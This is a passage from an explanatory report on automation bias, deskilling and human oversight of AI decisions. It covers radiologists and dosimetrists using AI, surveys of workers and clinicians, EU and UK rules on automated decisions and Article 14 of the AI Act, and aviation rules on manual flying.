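In the mammogram experiments, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, found something different when they observed radiologists at a major American hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one to look for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one to estimate children's bone age from X-rays. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

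Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. When a result surprised them, they tried to work out what might explain it and compared that with their own reasoning. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and mostly made their decisions as if they didn't have the tool.

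On paper, all three departments worked the same way, with a radiologist deciding after the AI gave its result. The observers saw that in two of them the AI contributed little except doubt. Watching radiologists work can't show whether this was under-reliance, because that depends on how often the AI was right when the two disagreed. Ignoring the tool deprived patients of a useful second opinion if it was usually right, but was sensible if it was usually wrong, in which case the hospital had wasted its money.

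Interrogating an AI result takes time, and a hospital that buys AI to speed up reading may not want to allow for it. The radiologist also needs her own reasons to weigh against the result. Someone who learned to read scans with the software running might have fewer such reasons.

### A year with planning software

The longest recent fieldwork on AI and skill was in cancer treatment. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed an AI system through its first 12 months at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system proposes radiation plans, which direct a dose at the tumour while sparing healthy organs. Specialists called dosimetrists used to draw up these plans by hand, for doctors and physicists to review. The researchers worked with 42 people, including eight hospital administrators. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and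 sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

By the hospital's own measures, the system was a success, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to produce three or four alternative plans for a patient now often stopped at one or two. She told the researchers that the AI's plan was decent and that it was tempting to accept it. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting", because he no longer sensed as readily that something in a plan was off. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

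The evidence for these changes is uneven. The researchers saw the dosimetrist make fewer plans, which is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it is not clear that she was relying on the software too much. If the first plan is good, drawing up three more is a waste of time, and nobody established how often a fourth plan would have been better. To check for lost skill, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. But Ehsan and colleagues describe this as an informal exercise and report no times from before or after, so the comparison seems to rest on people's memory of their earlier speed. The reporting also contains slips, such as quotations attributed to a fourteenth physicist when the paper lists only twelve.

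The researchers also changed what they were studying. When staff said they were accepting plans without knowing why the AI had suggested them, the team added a display showing who had altered a plan, when and why. In the later workshops, participants helped design a framework for protecting workers' skills. This was useful to the staff, but people who spend months discussing the loss of their expertise may become more likely to notice it, or to describe an ordinary bad day as a sign of it.

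Not everyone came to accept the AI's plans without question. Experienced staff tended to trust the AI in routine cases and to be wary in unusual ones, and one senior doctor ignored it when a patient's anatomy was odd. Some staff deliberately kept in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, much as Bainbridge had recommended for plant operators. A physicist organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet resembles the cognitive forcing that researchers have tested in the laboratory, but people seem to have enjoyed it. These were all individual habits. When one physicist argued for official practice time, an administrator doubted that anyone could win support for the idea when the department was 15% faster.

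Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used automated software without AI for more than ten years. When they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is much closer to a measurement of lost skill than the dosimetrists' remarks, because the accountants couldn't do some of their actual work. But the study covers one group after a decade of disuse, so it provides little evidence about how much skill people lose in a single year.

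### Critical thinking, as workers report it

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Six of the seven members of the team worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools. Each participant described up to three tasks they had done with generative AI. The researchers gave them examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code, then asked whether they had done any for each task. One nurse used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes and checked it against her hospital's guidelines. A teacher noticed that an AI-made picture about hand washing contained no soap dispensers and asked for a better one.

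Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of 936 examples, or 59%. The survey didn't measure how often they thought critically about similar tasks without AI, so it can't show whether that is high or low. For each task, participants also rated their confidence that the AI could do it on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For example, if the chance of reporting it was 60% at one confidence level, it would be about 43% at the next level up. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

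Trust in AI may make people stop thinking, but people also probably trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought whoever does them. Lee and colleagues asked how confident people were about a task but didn't measure how difficult it was, so they can't separate these explanations, and they say that their analysis does not establish causation. One participant had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and had not thought about it further, which seems a reasonable use of attention. Lee and colleagues argue, following Bainbridge, that people need practice on low-stakes tasks too. They may be right, but the survey asked about past tasks, so it didn't test this claim about later ability.

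Participants also compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI. They reported that AI reduced the effort of understanding information in 79% of the examples they rated, of putting ideas together in 76%, and of evaluating the quality of the result in 55%. In their written answers, many described spending less time finding information and more time checking it. A lawyer complained that the AI invented material to support whatever he was arguing, so he had to verify it by hand. Operators of automated plants went through the same shift from doing to checking, though a lawyer can usually choose when to check.

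People who report "less effort" may be thinking just as hard with better support, handing the thinking over, or doing less of it. Lee and colleagues found that some participants also confused the task becoming easier with the thinking becoming easier. To explain why they sometimes didn't think critically, 83 of the 319 participants mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they had no time. One salesperson said he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job, and couldn't think over the results. His difficulty, like that of a nurse with twenty seconds to approve each dose, is closer to a lack of time than a loss of skill.

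Al-Sibai (2025) reported the survey for the news site Futurism under a headline about people who "are losing critical thinking skills", although nobody had ever tested these workers' skills.

### Doctors' and nurses' worries

In June 2026, Scientific American reported that 70% of American nurses and 77% of doctors in a survey were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures match those in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the research firm Ipsos surveyed 152 nurses and 203 doctors from online panels between 11 and 14 March. With samples of this size, the difference between nurses and doctors could easily be due to chance.

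The survey's sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, benefits from worry about AI errors and fading skills. It sells UpToDate, a reference database for doctors, and its report lists UpToDate among the trusted places where clinicians check what an AI has told them. That doesn't make the answers false, and a larger survey by the American Medical Association, of nearly 1,700 doctors, found similar concerns. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) also ranks the loss of skill among those doctors' main worries.

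It is less clear whose skills the worried clinicians had in mind. The question on the report's chart is "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which a doctor might answer thinking of herself, her colleagues or the next generation. Of the 254 patients in the same survey, 68% were also concerned, and since they have no clinical skills to lose, their answers must be about other people. Many of the doctors' answers may be too. In *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), an interview study about software that reads ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), clinicians spoke of future doctors who might stop practising interpretation, which is a fear of never-skilling. Some added that skills had already been declining for a while. Scientific American's wording, that clinicians worry about losing their own skills, is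 therefore narrower than the survey question.

Doctors are using generative AI more despite concern about deskilling. The share using it at work at least once a week rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. Since 77% are concerned about deskilling, at least half of the doctors surveyed must be both concerned and regular users. Among doctors and nurses, 61% said AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care.

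Clinicians also described themselves as careful. Wolters Kluwer reports that 77% say they verify the AI's answers, and 73% are at least somewhat confident that they can judge whether an answer is clinically valid without consulting another source, but nobody checked either claim. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists might have been just as confident before the wrong suggestions misled them. The survey is good evidence that the worry is widespread, and a hospital could use it to argue that staff would welcome practice time, but it doesn't show whose skills have declined.

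### What developers say they can now do

Most surveys about skill ask what people fear. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues instead asked Microsoft software developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Three AI models proposed categories for the 331 usable answers, and two researchers reviewed and approved the categories. The models then sorted the answers. One researcher independently sorted 50 of them, and the results largely matched the models' sorting.

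| What developers described | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% | Finishing two substantial code changes in a day |
| Work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort | 36.9% | Covering a whole system after being limited to its back end |
| New kinds of work created by AI | 12.4% | Directing AI agents and checking what they produce |
| No specific task | 5.7% | |

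When asked about new abilities, the largest group described working faster. One developer said he could do everything without AI, only more slowly. In the second group, about two-thirds described work they had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity to do. The rest described jobs they had always been able to do but had never found worthwhile. In an hour, one developer used AI to write a script that saved 80 hours of tedious updates. Writing it by hand would have taken about 30 hours, so he would have left the updates undone.

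These benefits are real if the accounts are accurate, and they are easy to miss in studies that time people on familiar tasks. But the researchers invited 4,000 developers, and fewer than one in eleven replied. The 36.9% is 122 people, or 3% of those invited. No respondent said that AI didn't help at all, so people with little use for it may have ignored the invitation. Microsoft's developers also have unusually good access to AI tools, and an employer that sells such tools may attract people who like them.

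People can also finish a task with AI without having learned to do it. One developer never had time to learn React, a common toolkit for building the parts of programs that users see, but now contributes to those parts. The AI may have taught him React as he worked, which would be upskilling. Or he may no longer need to know it, in which case he might be as stuck without the AI as the consultants who could do data science only while they had it. More than a third of all the answers mentioned understanding or learning things faster, so some developers believe they are gaining knowledge as well as producing more.

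Such beliefs can be badly wrong. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment by Joel Becker and others in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used early 2025 AI tools on their own projects, but thought the tools had made them faster. The 19% is out of date because today's tools are much better, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge even something as simple as whether they have saved time. They may find it even harder to judge how much they have learned, as students in the Turkish trial did.

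Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers could turn into "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer follow. Their survey can't show whether this is happening, because it asked developers only about gains. One developer raised the worry unprompted, writing that as his knowledge of the field went stale, he would be more likely to miss the AI's mistakes. An employer could check for this by planting known errors in the work developers review, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who approve the work of AI agents.

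## Rules that require a human supervisor, and whether they work

Many people supervise automated systems because the law requires someone to. When a bank's software rejects a loan application or a police computer matches a face, a rule may require an employee to approve the result or give the person affected a right to have a person review it. These rules rely on supervisors to tell a machine's mistakes from its correct answers, but people often did this badly in experiments.

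### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When organisations rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

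The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could employ a clerk to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, then claim that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

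*OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the CJEU in 2023, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

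The court rejected this defence. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court as saying that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling did not ban credit scores, and the National Law Review reports that the court left it to a German court to determine whether German law contains a valid exception for them.

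After this ruling, a clerk's signature matters less than how closely the clerk's decisions usually follow the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that clerks sign every refusal at two banks. At one bank they refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and at the other they refuse 60. The score would probably count as the decision only at the first bank, though the court set no percentage.

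The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states left the change out.

Britain kept the European rule when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs or how often she should disagree with the software, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

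The answer matters less in Britain than in the EU, because the Act allows most solely automated decisions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank whose clerks approve everything without reading it may therefore be able to continue if it offers these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

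### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act regulates supervision more directly. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and medicine, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

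Nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, such as a face recognition camera, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

The EU originally planned to apply Article 14 to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on later dates, as reported in SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to know its effect.

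In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means to put a psychological concept into law. They describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Developers must make it possible for supervisors to be aware of the bias, while organisations must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But developers can do little more than design the screen well and warn about the bias, whereas organisations control how many cases each supervisor has to review and what happens to supervisors who slow the work down.

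Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching students about it helped only partly, and adding a second crew member didn't help. The double check for face recognition could work better than the second crew member did, because the two people have to verify the match separately. It would lose much of this advantage if the second person could see that the first had confirmed the match.

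### Green's case against these rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must be free to use their own judgment, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

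He points out that restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial cases, because a judge or social worker usually already has the final say. But officials don't necessarily use that power well. Police officers in London who checked the matches from a face recognition system believed them about three times as often as they were correct. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and so kept more people in jail. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. The officers relied on the software too much and the judges departed from it in harmful ways, so telling officials to trust software less would not have fixed both problems.

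Policies that require meaningful involvement usually call for the supervisor to understand the system and consider other evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. He also criticises official guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. If a system is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it twice, while a careless one who overrules it ten times at random does more harm but appears more independent by that standard.

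Green's other main argument is that these rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The program predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns that it was inaccurate and biased, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show them to judges if they may not change any.

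Green argues that the rules also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators who had used it. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use. The investigators resemble the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, though Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly.

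His argument about ability has a good deal of support, but it doesn't show that supervised software is worse than officials working alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did clearly better on average than people without it. An agency that would otherwise rely on unaided officials might therefore make better decisions with software, even if the officials supervise it poorly.

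The argument about legitimacy is harder to test. In the Wisconsin case, a court relied on human discretion to justify approving a program it had doubts about. A survey of policy documents can't show whether oversight rules generally lead agencies to use more bad systems. For that, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such rules.

### A test with recruiters and lenders

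The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested human oversight in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the work in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". As a stand-in for a job, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300 when invested, and chose how much to repay.

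The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 of them had no AI, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

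Even when the AI's grades favoured one applicant as strongly as possible, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares how well the professionals' chosen applicants did with how well the AI's did.

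| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: points repaid by the AI's choices | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by the professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by the AI's choices | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance, and having AI didn't improve their results. They would have done better by following it, but the table may overstate the gain because the researchers trained the AI on the same pool of applicants and kept none back for a separate test.

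Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the one against Italians, while the generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The paper reports that the generic AI also created a new bias against women, but the detailed analysis in the longer report describes only a reduction in the bias against men.

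Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't prevent discrimination by AI, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that oversight may perpetuate it. The results support the first conclusion, because the generic AI's preferences affected people's choices despite the warning. But the analysis doesn't compare those choices with what the AI would have chosen alone. People who followed a strongly biased system only slightly more often than chance can't have passed on all its bias. They probably reduced it, but lost the benefit of the system's better predictions by doing so.

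The experiment also shows a limit of the SCHUFA ruling. The AI's grade influenced who got the loan, but it would probably not count as a decision under Article 22, because a bank whose staff follow the strongest recommendation only 55% of the time hardly "draws strongly" on it.

In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should overrule the AI, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. A recruiter who sees her role this way may catch errors that cost the company money, but she gives little protection to applicants disadvantaged by the company's own habits.

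Direct tests of this kind are rare. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work on recruitment, note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together.

### What human review can add

Green doesn't want governments to leave decisions entirely to software. A program applies the same rules to everyone, including people whose circumstances its designers never considered. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues that lenders need human judgment for ambiguous cases. For example, a woman on parental leave may look like a poor risk because her income has fallen, although she will return to her old salary in three months. A loan officer can find this out by asking her.

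Some of the best evidence that staff catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software there scores reports of child abuse or neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. A fault made it show wrong scores for some cases. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result as an exception to the general pattern.

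The results in Pennsylvania and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment may have differed because of what the reviewers knew. The county's staff had information about the family from the person who reported the concern. The recruiters and lenders saw only facts that the AI also had, so they had little basis for correcting it. Human review is more promising when the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

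An appeal can supply that knowledge, because the person affected can explain what the software missed. But it helps only those who appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 500 loans. If 5% of those applicants appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of the refusals she sees, 20 people get their loans and 480 don't. Green also objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right. A right of appeal is worth having, but it can't replace checking the system itself.

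Some people would want a human to hear them even if the result were the same. If the authorities may take a child away, the parent can reasonably expect to explain herself to someone who can understand her and change the decision. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. This argument from dignity applies even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the machine, provided she listens, so it doesn't justify using a clerk who approves everything. The argument is weaker for minor decisions, since few people would want a hearing about a small automatic correction to a tax bill.

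### Testing the supervision first

Green would instead require institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. He would ban some uses, including face recognition by the police, because he thinks they would be unjust even if the software were accurate.

For other uses, the algorithm's role should depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly on its own, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In cases between these, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

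The agency would also have to test the proposed supervision. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then repeating them with the officials who would use the system. If the results were good enough, the agency would publish them and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires City Council approval before city departments can use surveillance technology. After adopting an algorithm, the agency would keep checking how staff used it, because this can change over time, as it has with judges' use of risk scores.

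Elected politicians can approve bad systems too. Australian ministers backed Robodebt, so a vote alone might not have stopped it. But a duty to publish a justification would have made it harder to go ahead without addressing government lawyers' advice that the law needed to change.

Regulators could apply the same idea to Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff attended a course. An employer would have to give staff cases with known errors to find out whether they notice mistakes.

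Such trials are expensive partly because they need many errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated success rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. In a realistic trial of a good system, where only one case in 50 contains an error, reviewers would need to check 10,000 cases to encounter 200 errors. Including errors more often saves time, but may make reviewers more alert than they would be at work.

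### Rules that keep pilots in practice

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it doesn't require supervisors to practise the task without it. American aviation has more experience with people losing skills they don't practise. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety notice warning that errors in manual flying had increased, and that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce pilots' manual skills. It encouraged airlines to cover hand-flying in training and to let pilots do it on ordinary flights when the workload was low. The notice was only advice, and it didn't set a minimum number of hand-flown approaches or require airlines to record them.

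In January 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was in a poor position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not ensured that airlines' training programmes paid enough attention to manual flying. The FAA also had no adequate way to assess how well pilots monitored the automation. The inspector general recommended that the FAA develop measures of monitoring skill and standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in flying by hand.

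The FAA issued another notice about manual flying in 2017 and longer guidance in 2022. It had no reliable figures for how often pilots flew by hand before the first notice, so it is unknown whether that notice led them to do so more often. Haslbeck and Hoermann's simulator study gives good reason to expect that more hand-flying would help, but it doesn't show what effect a notice to airlines has.

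Pilots also can't practise hand-flying on ordinary flights in some of the conditions where they may need it. At the usual cruising altitudes, aircraft fly only 1,000 feet above or below one another and normally have to use automatic altitude control. The 2013 notice therefore suggested practising at other altitudes. The crew of Air France 447 had to take over at 35,000 feet, where this advice would have given them no practice.

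Simulators can fill that gap. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train their pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the two problems the Air France crew faced. Unlike the notices, this training is mandatory, and an inspector can check whether a pilot has completed it. It is harder to tell whether the training prevents crashes, because airliner stalls are too rare for accident counts to show a difference within a few years. A pilot who recovers well in a planned session may also do worse when a stall surprises her, as happened in Casner's experiment with unexpected emergencies.
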